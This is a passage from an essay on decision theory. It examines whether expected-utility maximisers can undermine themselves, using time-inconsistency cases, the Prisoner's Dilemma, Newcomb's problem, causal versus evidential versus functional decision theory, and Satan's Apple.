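Correctly predicting one's own choices can also look like a handicap. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, find that self-knowledge makes people less likely to put off tasks with immediate costs, but makes them act too soon when the reward is immediate. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 4 if the agent drinks it today, 7 tomorrow and 10 the day after, and the agent always halves the value of drinking it later. A naive agent expects to wait until the third day, which it values at 5, so it leaves the bottle alone today. Tomorrow it compares 7 with 5 and drinks the wine. An agent that foresees this knows that if it waits today, it will drink the wine tomorrow. It values that at 3.5, so it drinks the wine today for 4.

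A judge who counts all days equally will say that foresight left the agent 3 worse off, even though it left the agent 0.5 better off by the agent's own utility function today. The agent would have liked to wait for the third day, but it couldn't because it had no way to bind itself.

The size of this bias in people depends on the circumstances. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide tasks between two weeks, once two days before the first workday and again on that day. Making the arrangement risky significantly weakened the workers' tendency to favour the present.

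### Which self should decide?

Strotz doubted that what the person wants could settle this, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He suggested trusting people to divide resources between future dates as long as none of the dates is close. In the example, his rule favours today's judgement of the task, which gives equal weight to its burden and its return. The rule is sensible for impatience, but it doesn't help when a person's values change.

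Burri (2022), in her review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew proposes that Fernando maximise a weighted sum of the utilities of his past, present and future selves. Suppose the commitment is worth 4 to his present self and −6 to his retired self. If these selves get weights $w$ and $1-w$, and his past selves get none, the sum is $4w - 6(1-w)$, so he should commit if $w$ is above 0.6.

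Burri objects that rationality, on Pettigrew's account, hardly constrains the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to the present self's. But Burri points out that, by this rule, someone with the opposite history, who loves portraits now and will be generous later, should also bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give the morally better values more weight. That may be right, but it is a moral judgement about which preferences should count for more, and expected utility theory doesn't supply one.

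### Two prisoners

Two people can harm each other in the same way that two selves can. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, each prisoner cares only about their own sentence.

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years each | Free; partner gets 8 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years; partner goes free | 1 year each |

Confessing saves a prisoner three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner stays silent. If the prisoner has credence $q$ that the partner will confess, confessing saves $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$ years on average, which is positive for any $q$. This assumes that the prisoner's choice neither affects the partner's choice nor gives any evidence about it. Two maximisers therefore both confess and get five years each, although they would have got one year each if both had stayed silent.

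Each prisoner would have spent longer in prison by staying silent, given what the other did. Neither could choose for both of them to stay silent, so neither passed over a better option. A judge who wants the shortest combined sentence will call both confessions mistakes, but that judge has a different utility function from either prisoner's.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines cooperators telling maximisers that cooperation does better even in self-interested terms. He replies that *we* do better if we all cooperate, but *each* of us does worse than he could have done. Self-interest theory, on which each person should make their own life go as well as possible, is a theory of individual rationality and was not meant as a code for groups. Parfit thinks that if self-interested people had to choose a code to teach in schools, by their own theory they should vote for some version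 of morality.

The prisoners would also vote for penalties. If confessing added more than three years to a prisoner's sentence, both would stay silent, and both would prefer that to getting five years. Parfit thinks true dilemmas are rare between two people, because they can usually respond to each other's choices, but common in large groups. In an overfished sea, for example, each fisherman may gain by catching more, but all lose if everyone does.

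The same pattern can arise within one life. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) describes a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger at 60. At 20 he can sign away \$50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give \$50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift is the better choice by his values at the time, whatever he does at the other age. He therefore makes both gifts and they cancel out, though at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

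### Shared goals can still fail

Giving everyone the same goal removes the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee the best result. In another of Fullhart's cases, two doctors, Slice and Patch, can save a patient only by operating together. If only one comes to the hospital, the patient will get her hopes up and die in greater distress. Each doctor knows the other will stay at home with a sick child. So each does best to stay at home too, even if both care most about saving the patient.

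Parfit points out that a theory that gives everyone the same aim never directs people away from the best outcome. If Slice and Patch both come to the hospital, neither could have done better by acting differently, so both have followed the theory. But if both stay at home, they have also followed it, so the theory doesn't determine which of these outcomes they should bring about.

Fullhart distinguishes two ways of judging such cases. The *Act Perspective* takes as given what will happen at other points of choice, while the *Pattern Perspective* compares whole combinations of choices. He argues that only the Act Perspective should guide action. Suppose 100,000 people could overthrow a dictator if they all took off their tracking bracelets at once, but the regime will torture and execute anyone who does so if the revolt fails. On the Pattern Perspective, it is best for everyone to take off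 their bracelet, but on the Act Perspective, someone who knows that at least one other person will lose their nerve should keep theirs on.

An ideal maximiser takes the Act Perspective, because it chooses only among its own options and uses all of its credences about what others will do. Neither of the doctors, Slice and Patch, could have saved the patient alone. One might object that the Act Perspective lets them excuse each other, but it still allows us to criticise them as a pair, or to criticise how much each cares about the patient.

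### Does a self-defeating theory refute itself?

Parfit classifies self-defeating theories by two distinctions. *Direct* self-defeat comes from successfully doing what a theory recommends. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, describes *indirect* self-defeat as coming from trying to follow the theory or being disposed to do so. Self-defeat is *individual* if a person who follows the theory thereby frustrates their own aims, and *collective* if everyone following it frustrates each person's aims.

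| | Individually | Collectively |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | The nobleman follows his present aims at 20 and at 60 | Both prisoners confess |
| Indirectly | Someone is less happy because they always pursue their own happiness | A community is worse off because everyone always tries to bring about the best outcome |

Direct individual self-defeat would conflict with the guarantee if the person's utility function stayed the same and their credences changed only through learning. Parfit argues that self-interest theory can't be self-defeating in this way, because it gives a person the same aim throughout life. The nobleman can defeat himself this way because his aims change. The prisoners don't threaten the guarantee either, since it is about the options of a single agent.

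Indirect self-defeat is less straightforward. Some dispositions help an agent because other people can foresee them, but Parfit's example of a writer called Kate doesn't depend on anyone else. Kate's strongest desire is to write good books. This desire makes writing rewarding for her, but it also leads her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she cared less, she would stop overworking, but she would find writing boring and be less happy overall.

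Suppose Kate's happiness is 8 with the strong desire, even counting her collapses, and 5 with a weaker one. If we take happiness as her utility function, she is self-undermining in expectation each time she overworks. An ideal maximiser of happiness would never overwork, and would end up at 5. The guarantee still holds, because the maximiser takes the best option it has at every point, and having Kate's desire isn't one of its options. If a pill could give it her desire, it would take the pill and stop being an ideal maximiser of happiness. Pettigrew's proof that a maximiser would keep its rule doesn't cover this case, because the proof assumes that a rule's value depends only on the options it selects, and Kate's desire also changes how much she enjoys her work.

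Parfit defends self-interest theory against the objection that a theory refutes itself if it makes its followers worse off. Under this theory, Kate has one aim, which is that her life go as well as possible. She isn't required always to act in her own interest if being that sort of person would be worse for her, and she should keep her strong desire. A doctor isn't to blame if a patient dies after refusing advice to move to a healthier climate. Likewise, it isn't a flaw in the theory if people are less happy because they kept a disposition that, under the theory, they should have lost.

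Parfit accepts that the theory then recommends becoming someone who will sometimes act irrationally by its own standard. His reply works if the theory is a standard for judging choices, but it doesn't show that people should consult the theory whenever they choose. Fullhart notes that philosophers usually answer indirect self-defeat this way, and that the answer doesn't work against direct self-defeat. The prisoners get five years each because they meet the standard, however they made their decisions.

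## Does the guarantee hold when others predict the agent's choice?

Both prisoners confessed because neither's choice affected the other's or gave evidence about it. Without an assumption like this, "expected utility" and the guarantee each have more than one meaning.

When an agent's choice affects how likely an outcome is, the agent should clearly use a different probability of that outcome for each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 30% if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 9 − 2 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility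 of 3, so he should study.

But an option can also be evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, it is more likely to land heads next time, although the first toss has no influence on the second. *Evidential expected utility* takes all such evidence into account, by using the probability of each state given that the agent takes the option:

$$EEU(A) = \sum_i P(s_i \mid A)\,u(A,s_i).$$

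*Causal expected utility* uses the probability that a state would hold if the agent took the option, written $P(A > s_i)$:

$$CEU(A) = \sum_i P(A > s_i)\,u(A,s_i).$$

If the option can't affect the state, $P(A > s_i)$ is $P(s_i)$. Both formulas give the student 7 and 3, because studying is evidence of passing only because it affects whether the student passes. The formulas can disagree in *Newcomblike* problems, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines as those where an action is evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

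### One box or two?

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box containing either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

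Suppose the agent's utility is linear in dollars, and let $q$ be its credence, while it is deciding, that the opaque box is full.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 | 1,000,000$q$ |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000 |

The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. The evidential value of taking both is (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000. An evidential maximiser therefore takes one box. A causal maximiser takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both yields \$1,000 more than taking one, whatever $q$ is.

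The predictor can be much less accurate than this. An evidential maximiser takes only one box as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, while a causal maximiser takes both even if the predictor is never wrong.

The one-step proof of the guarantee works with either the causal or the evidential formula for expected utility. But each agent is self-undermining by the other's measure. The evidential agent takes one box, which has 1,000 less causal expected utility than taking both, while the causal agent takes both, which has 979,000 less evidential expected utility than taking one.

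The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it in favour of the evidential side that causalists have to accept that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable option over a more desirable one. This follows because an option's evidential expected utility equals how desirable the agent finds it. Causalists can reply that this kind of desirability measures how good it would be to *learn* that one had taken the option. They follow Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished an option's value as news from its power to achieve the agent's goals.

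### Paying to lose a choice

Now suppose that, before the predictor studies a causal maximiser, someone offers it a way to bind itself to taking one box. Its decision still affects what the predictor will do. It expects \$990,000 if it binds itself, but only \$11,000 if it doesn't, because it knows it will then take both boxes. It would therefore pay up to \$979,000 for the binding. Once the predictor has left, it would pay up to \$1,000 to be released from it.

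Unlike Strotz's agent, whose discounting gave it different preferences each day, this agent has the same utility function throughout. It has learned nothing surprising, and has only lost its influence over the contents of the box. Each choice has the highest causal expected utility when the agent makes it, yet the earlier agent rejects the rule that the later agent follows. The theorem about keeping to plans doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that the agent's plan doesn't affect the probability of events, and here the plan affects the prediction.

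Pettigrew's proof that expected utility theory recommends itself doesn't help either, because it relies on Savage's assumption that options and states are independent. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal maximiser that could rewrite itself would stop using the causal rule for future problems but keep it for problems already under way. If it rewrote itself on Monday, for example, it would take one box from a predictor who studied it the day after, but both boxes from one who studied it the day before. They think this counts heavily against the causal rule as a theory of rationality.

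Some causalists accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, someone who takes both boxes chooses correctly but may have prepared badly for the problem. The view is consistent, but it implies that a maximiser may stop endorsing its own plans.

Evidential maximisers have the same difficulty if they see the result of a prediction before they choose. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her \$1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at \$1,000,000.

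Once in the city, both kinds of maximiser refuse to pay. Paying can't cause the rescue, which has already happened, and the agent doesn't need more evidence that it has survived. But if the agent knows it would refuse, it can't sincerely promise to pay, so it has a 99% chance of being left to die and an expected loss of \$990,000. An agent that would pay has a 99% chance of losing only \$1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an expected loss of \$10,990. While still in the desert, both kinds of maximiser would sign a contract that forced them to pay.

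### Does the predictor just reward irrationality?

People who take one box from Newcomb's predictor usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers cite this as evidence that they are right. The philosopher Lewis defends two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replying that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their boxes held no million when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

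People can be rewarded for bad reasoning. A forum post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, imagines someone who gets a reward for sincerely believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The reward doesn't improve the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the rule of always picking the option that comes first alphabetically. This rule would do very well if a predictor rewarded exactly those who followed it, but we wouldn't conclude that it was a good rule.

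Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor rewards a choice, however the agent arrives at it, so an agent only has to take one box predictably. They also object that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what causalists are supposed to prove. This second point seems right, but it also applies to the argument for one-boxing. The one-boxers' wealth doesn't prove that they chose well unless we already accept that an agent should care about what its choice indicates as well as what it causes.

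Lewis accepts that the argument is a stand-off. He tried to imagine a predictor who would embarrass one-boxers in the same way, by leaving a million for anyone she expects to make the choice with lower *evidential* expected utility. He found that no such predictor is possible if the agent knows her policy and trusts her accuracy. Suppose that taking one box is evidentially worse. She then rewards people she expects to take one box, so taking one box is strong evidence of a million, which makes it the better choice. Supposing that taking both is worse leads to a similar contradiction. If neither is worse, she never leaves a million, so taking both is better by \$1,000, which is also a contradiction.

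Lewis's proof concerns what the agent expects when it chooses, so it doesn't protect an evidential maximiser that sees the prediction's result first, as in the desert case. Causal maximisers may also do worse than Newcomb's problem suggests. In that problem, they only miss a prize they never thought they could get, and they wouldn't pay more than \$1,000 to play. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game that a causal maximiser pays to play even though it loses money on average.

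### The adversarial offer

A seller offers two boxes at \$1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. If she predicted that the buyer would buy box 1, only box 2 has money in it, and if she predicted no purchase, both boxes do. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be the buyer's credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. The chance that box 1 has money in it is $p_0 + p_2$, and the chance that box 2 does is $p_0 + p_1$. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two chances add up to

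$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1.$$

So at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing \$3. A causal maximiser can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it expects to gain at least (0.5 × \$3) − \$1 = \$0.50 from buying that box, and therefore buys one.

But whichever box the buyer chooses, the seller had a 75% chance of predicting the choice and leaving that box empty, so the purchase is worth (0.25 × 3) − 1 = −\$0.25 on average. The figures below are for a buyer that starts with credences of 0.5 in buying box 1, 0.3 in buying box 2 and 0.2 in buying neither.

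| | Chance of \$3 before deciding | Causal expected utility | Chance of \$3 given this choice | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% | −0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | 70% | 1.10 | 25% | −0.25 |
| Buy neither | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The causal maximiser buys box 2, and the evidential maximiser buys nothing. Once the causal maximiser has paid, it agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty and worth less than it cost.

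The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time and the prize is \$2.25 instead of \$3, the buyer still expects to gain at least \$0.125 from one of the boxes but loses \$0.10 on average. Real people are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

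They then add a second offer that turns the average loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer for \$0.20. The causal maximiser knows that if it refuses, it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose \$0.25 on average, so it pays. It has lost \$0.20 for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

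The causal maximiser's decision on Monday is reasonable, given what it will do on Tuesday. Even an evential maximiser would pay on Monday if it knew it would use the causal rule the next day. The loss comes from Tuesday's choice. Causalists can explain why the agent changes its mind in Newcomb's problem, because it loses its influence over the prediction between the two decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such loss of influence occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction was already complete on Sunday. The only change is that the agent treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict on Monday and as something it can vary freely on Tuesday.

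A causalist might reply that we shouldn't judge a series of choices as if it were a single option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a common view that an agent evaluates only the options it can adopt immediately, and that a series is rational if each choice in it is. This reply may excuse the Monday payment, but it doesn't help with the simple offer, which involves only one choice.

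### When deciding makes the other option better

A more promising reply is that the causal maximiser shouldn't have bought a box, because the decision to buy one is evidence that the other box would be better. Gibbard and Harper described a decision with this feature in 1978, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) adds dollar values. A man in Damascus learns from Death that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay, or pay \$1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted yesterday where the man would be, and his predictions are always right. If they are in the same city tomorrow, the man dies. The man values his life at \$1,000.

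If $p$ is his credence that he will stay, it is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. The causal expected utility is then $1{,}000(1-p)$ for staying and $1{,}000p - 1$ for fleeing.

| Credence that he will stay | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 999 |
| 90% | 100 | 899 |
| 50.05% | 499.50 | 499.50 |
| 0% | 1,000 | −1 |

The more confident the agent is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and the more confident he is that he will flee, the better staying looks. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the agent should take this into account as he deliberates. If he starts out 90% confident that he will stay, he notices that fleeing looks better, becomes more confident that he will flee, and recalculates. If he adjusts gradually, he ends up 50.05% confident of staying and indifferent between the two options.

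Joyce holds that he may then do either, and that regretting it afterwards doesn't show he was irrational. Frank Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the choice. Whichever option the man chooses, he dies, because Death has also predicted how his deliberation will end. An evidential maximiser dies too, but it has no trouble deciding. It values staying at 0 and fleeing at −1, so it stays and saves the dollar.

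An option is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent supposes it will choose that option. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is ratifiable, but neither staying nor fleeing is. Some philosophers suggest choosing the option that falls short of its alternative by less. If the man is going to stay, fleeing would be better by 999, and if he is going to flee, staying would be better by 1,001. By this rule he should stay, as an evidential maximiser would.

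Causalists can defend themselves by pointing out that none of the three choices in the adversarial offer is ratifiable. Schwarz argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that an option is rational only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the agent already knows what it is choosing. A causal maximiser should therefore stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't predict which box the maximiser will end up buying, that box has about a 50% chance of containing \$3, and the maximiser gains \$0.50 on average. It does better than the evidential maximiser, which buys nothing.

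Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that agents can't always be unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can work out what it will do. She can also leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. Schwarz accepts that no choice is then stable, and suggests either that buying nothing is intuitively best or that rationality doesn't settle what to do. The first answer avoids the loss but needs a further principle to justify it. The second leaves an ideal maximiser without guidance in a problem where declining to buy is obviously safe.

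Another of Schwarz's examples, from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, doesn't depend on indecision about the losing choice. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay \$60 to swap it for the next one (B for A, C for B, or A for C). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, \$100 in the box after that and a debt of \$100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it decides to keep A, it can infer that B contains \$100, so swapping would gain \$40. If it decides to swap, it can infer that A contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping still gains \$40. A causal maximiser therefore always swaps, and almost always loses \$60. An evidential maximiser keeps its first box and breaks even.

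Schwarz thinks this case is closer to Newcomb's problem than it looks. After the first choice, a causal maximiser usually holds a box containing a debt and an evidential maximiser usually holds an empty one, so the causal maximiser has worse options through no fault of its own. That is true of the second choice. But the boxes contain a debt for the causal maximiser because the predictor expects it to swap. If it predictably kept its first box, it would lose nothing.

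### What goes wrong for evidential maximisers

Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the money evidential agents get from Newcomb's predictor doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. If that's right, the cases so far don't show that a maximiser should always use the evidential formula.

The traditional counterexample is an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth \$1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth \$1,000,000. The chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Suppose that everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody else does. The evidential value of smoking is then 1,000 + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 11,000, and the evidential value of abstaining is 990,000. These are the same numbers as in Newcomb's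 problem, so the evidential maximiser gives up smoking, even though this does not lower its chance of cancer.

Evidentialists often reply with the *tickle defence*. An agent with the lesion will notice a craving to smoke. Once it knows about the craving, its decision to smoke gives it no further evidence of a lesion, so it may as well smoke. But similar reasoning can lead it to take both of Newcomb's boxes if it knows the beliefs and desires on which the prediction was based. The defence also depends on the agent understanding the causes of its choice, so it may fail if a predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

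Soares and Levinstein prefer a case where this defence doesn't apply. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. A perfectly accurate and honest predictor finds out whether it does, and also predicts whether she would pay \$1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she wouldn't.

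Suppose she receives it. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites, so the evidential value of paying is −1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that there are termites, so the evidential value of refusing is −1,000,000. An evidential maximiser therefore pays, while a causal maximiser refuses because paying can't get rid of termites.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A homeowner who would refuse to pay loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 = \$10,000 on average. One who would pay has the same risk of termites and also pays \$1,000 in the 99% of cases without them, so she loses \$10,990 on average. Before the letter arrives, an evidential maximiser would therefore pay up to \$990 to bind itself to refuse. If it is not bound, it pays when it gets the letter, because refusing would then be evidence of termites.

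An evidential maximiser may also refuse free information. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 in the first after seeing the million. An evidential maximiser that sees the million takes both boxes, because the million is there whatever it does. It can therefore expect to find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts what the agent will do while wearing it, the problem becomes the original one again, and the agent takes one box and can expect \$990,000 instead of \$11,000.

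Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the act of looking is itself evidence about what is in the box. Once the predictor has left, a causal maximiser gains nothing from the blindfold, because it takes both boxes with or without it.

### Choosing a whole policy

Causal and evidential maximisers both run into trouble by re-evaluating their options after a predictor has responded to what they will do. The alternative is to evaluate a whole policy in advance and then follow it. If $\pi$ is a policy, its *policy-level expected utility* is

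$$PEU(\pi) = \sum_i P(s_i\,;\pi)\,u(\pi,s_i),$$

where $P(s_i\,;\pi)$ is the probability of state $s_i$, before the agent has observed anything, if $\pi$ is its policy. This probability takes into account how others respond to the policy. In the desert, the policy of paying is worth −10,990 and the policy of refusing is worth −990,000, so the agent pays when it reaches the city. For the homeowner, refusing is worth −10,000 and paying is worth −10,990, so she refuses.

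The formula doesn't specify how to calculate $P(s_i\,;\pi)$. One approach is to use causal expected utility from a time before the first decision. On Monday, an agent that does this won't pay the \$0.20, because refusing both offers is a better policy whatever the seller predicted, so it avoids the certain loss. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday the policy of buying a box still looks better than buying nothing, and an agent that follows it loses \$0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent also still loses money on average in the simple version of the offer. They add that this approach makes the right choice depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this approach, it should take one box, because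 on Thursday it could still affect the prediction. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint, it should take both.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* avoids this dependence on timing. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators that give the same answer because they are doing the same sum, though neither affects the other. Under this theory, an agent should consider each answer its decision procedure could give, and suppose that every accurate model of the procedure would give that answer too. Such an agent takes one box and buys nothing from the seller. It also smokes, because the lesion is not a model of its decision procedure.

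This requires the agent to reason about something impossible. If its decision procedure leads it to take one box, supposing that the same procedure leads it to take both is like supposing that a correct sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call that lack the theory's main drawback compared with the causal theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians often reason about claims that may turn out to be impossible. But the theory can't be used to get definite advice until someone specifies which other facts would change along with the agent's decision. The predictor's accuracy makes this obvious in their examples, but it is less clear what to suppose about somebody who only roughly resembles the agent.

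The more serious objection is that the agent has to follow its policy even when it can see that this leaves it worse off. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, it leaves \$1,000 behind, although nothing it does now could remove the million. Schwarz defends taking both boxes even in the ordinary problem, because it guarantees \$1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent inclined to take both will find the second box empty 99 times out of 100. This is a strong reason to want, before the prediction, to be an agent that takes only one box, but a much weaker reason to leave the \$1,000 once the million is in sight, unless one already thinks that a good policy can justify an act that no longer does any good.

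### What is left of the guarantee?

For a causal maximiser, the guarantee holds for each choice considered separately. The agent never takes an option when another has higher causal expected utility by its current credences. This protection is weak in an unstable decision, because settling on an option can change those credences and make another option better. If the guarantee must still hold after the agent has taken its own decision into account, there may be no option that satisfies it. The wider result, that a maximiser will want to keep to its plans, fails for a causal maximiser whenever its later choices are evidence about a prediction it could once have influenced. The \$0.20 payment shows that this wider result can fail even when the prediction came before both choices.

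An evidential maximiser also keeps the guarantee for single choices, and it avoids the problem of instability because it evaluates each option assuming it will take that option. But it may want to abandon a plan after learning what a predictor has done, and it may pay to avoid learning this.

The guarantee holds for a policy maximiser's policy as a whole. No available policy was better by the measure the agent used at the start, and the agent never wants to switch. However, it sometimes takes an option that is worse, by both causal and evidential expected utility, given everything it knows when it acts. If "by its own credences at that time" means its credences after looking into the boxes, leaving the \$1,000 is self-undermining in expectation. The agent can deny this only by judging the act as part of a policy it would have chosen before it looked.

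## Does the guarantee hold with unlimited stakes or endless choices?

The patient, the gamblers and the miners' rescuers all had a best option, even if it sometimes turned out badly. Some decisions have no best option. Suppose an agent may name any number below 1 and will receive that much utility. If it names 0.9, it could have had 0.99. Whatever number $x$ it names, $(1+x)/2$ is also below 1 and would have given it more utility.

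Since no option has the highest expected utility, an ideal maximiser has no option to choose, and the guarantee does not apply. Any agent that names a number is self-undermining in expectation, but this is a weak criticism when the agent could not avoid it. The agent can at least keep the loss small, for example by naming 0.999, which gives up less than 0.001.

If utility has no upper limit, an ideal maximiser with endless choices may not even be able to get close to the best possible outcome. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If each extra year adds less, so that your utility approaches a limit, they advise picking a very large number. If every year adds the same amount, then whatever lifespan you pick, there are others that are better by as much as you like. In that case they would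 rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two, but stop asking which choice is rational.

Real agents avoid this problem because their resources are limited. A computer with fixed memory and a deadline can output only finitely many numbers, so one of them is the largest.

### Satan's Apple

A problem can also lack a best option because it consists of infinitely many small choices. In Arntzenius and colleagues' main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares more about staying than about any amount of apple.

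Suppose that piece $n$ adds $1/2^n$ to her utility and that leaving the Garden subtracts 10.

| Pieces Eve takes | Utility from apple | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Piece 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pieces 1 to 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Every even-numbered piece | 0.33 | −9.67 |
| Every piece | 1 | −9 |

Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gets her more apple, and she still doesn't have to leave. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes piece 1, and taking it still gets her more apple. So she does better with piece 1 whatever else she takes. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by taking nothing.

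Satan's claim about each piece is correct, but he wrongly infers that Eve should choose a set containing every piece. The inference would be sound if she had finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit, and their green trousers go better than any other pair with every combination of shirt and shoes. With finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This proof relies on there being a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, because adding a piece improves any finite set, and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing. If she has to choose a whole set at once, she should take some large finite number of pieces, such as the first million.

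*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a series of choices that converges on a "limit choice" much worse than the series would suggest. As Eve takes more pieces, her utility approaches 1, but taking all of them gives her −9. The button that either doubles the world's utility or destroys everything follows the same pattern if utility has no upper limit. Planning one more press is always better, but pressing forever destroys the world with probability 1.

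### Can Eve stop herself?

Now suppose Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Backward induction can't help her because it starts from the last choice, and there is no last choice.

If Eve can bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she is again choosing a whole set. If she can't, whether she should take a piece depends on how she expects that choice to affect her later ones. She should refuse piece 1 if she thinks taking it would lead her to take all the rest and refusing it would lead her to refuse them. But if she is sure that no choice affects any later one, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because when she reaches the next piece, taking it is still better than refusing it.

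The binding also has to be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that it would fail if Eve had even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each piece. If that chance were one in ten million every time, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and in charge of one piece. All of them want only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the rest should reason the same way about their own pieces. An evidential maximiser in his place might refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers are refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

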